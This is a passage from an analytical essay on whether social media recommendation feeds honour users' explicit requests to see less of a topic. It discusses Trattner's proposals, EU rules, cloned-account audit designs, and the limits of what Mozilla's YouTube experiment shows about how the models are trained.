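The argument for following a user's instruction over their behaviour is that the instruction is often meant to overrule the behaviour. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a user's impulsive side keeps watching what their reflective side would rather avoid. Someone trying to give up gambling who has asked not to see betting videos doesn't withdraw that request by watching one, and may need it more than ever. The feed also supplied the video, and watching one that started by itself is much weaker evidence of a change of mind than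 searching for one.

Trattner proposes separating two kinds of request. A removal or a pause should hold for its stated duration unless the user deliberately changes it, while a milder "show less" can adapt to what the user does next. The app should make clear which one the user is choosing. This division seems sensible because it accommodates users who want either kind. It still depends on the platform classifying topics correctly, and Trattner wants apps to explain how they interpreted a request so that people can correct it.

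The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and how users can influence them, but it doesn't specify how long a user's instruction should last. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend that feedback have lasting effects, but they are voluntary.

Trattner also suggests testing whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed date. Cloned accounts would suit this test well. Two clones could reject the same topic and keep using the app, with one avoiding the topic entirely and the other watching it once a week. Comparing them would show whether the rejection wears off over time or is overridden by later viewing, which the TikTok experiment could not distinguish.

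### What an audit can reveal about training

These results don't show what a platform's models learn to optimise. Mozilla concludes that YouTube isn't very interested in what its users want and prefers methods that drive engagement. Its experiment can't support this conclusion, and Mozilla acknowledges in the same chapter that it doesn't know how YouTube handles the feedback internally.

A strong response to a button doesn't prove that the model was trained with dislikes as labels, since using them only as input features produced a moderate response in Google's simulation. A platform could also train only on clicks and watch time and use a filter to remove the topics users reject. In an audit, that platform might look more responsive than one whose training objective includes every dislike.

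Audits can rule out some explanations. Pressing "not interested" reduced videos even from channels that the accounts had never rejected, so YouTube can't have been using only a list of blocked videos and channels. A few presses from one account are also a negligible part of a large platform's training data, so a change within 200 videos almost certainly comes from how the system uses that account's history, or from a rule, rather than from retraining.

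Weak responses are just as hard to interpret. A model trained on dislikes as labels can learn that a certain kind of viewer tends to reject prank videos, and then show fewer of them to all such viewers, including those who never press the button. In Mozilla's experiment, the placebo group and the other groups all used the same YouTube, so any such benefit reached all of them and the comparison couldn't detect it. Measuring it requires a live test like Google's, which compared models trained with and without dislikes, and outsiders can't run one without the company's help.
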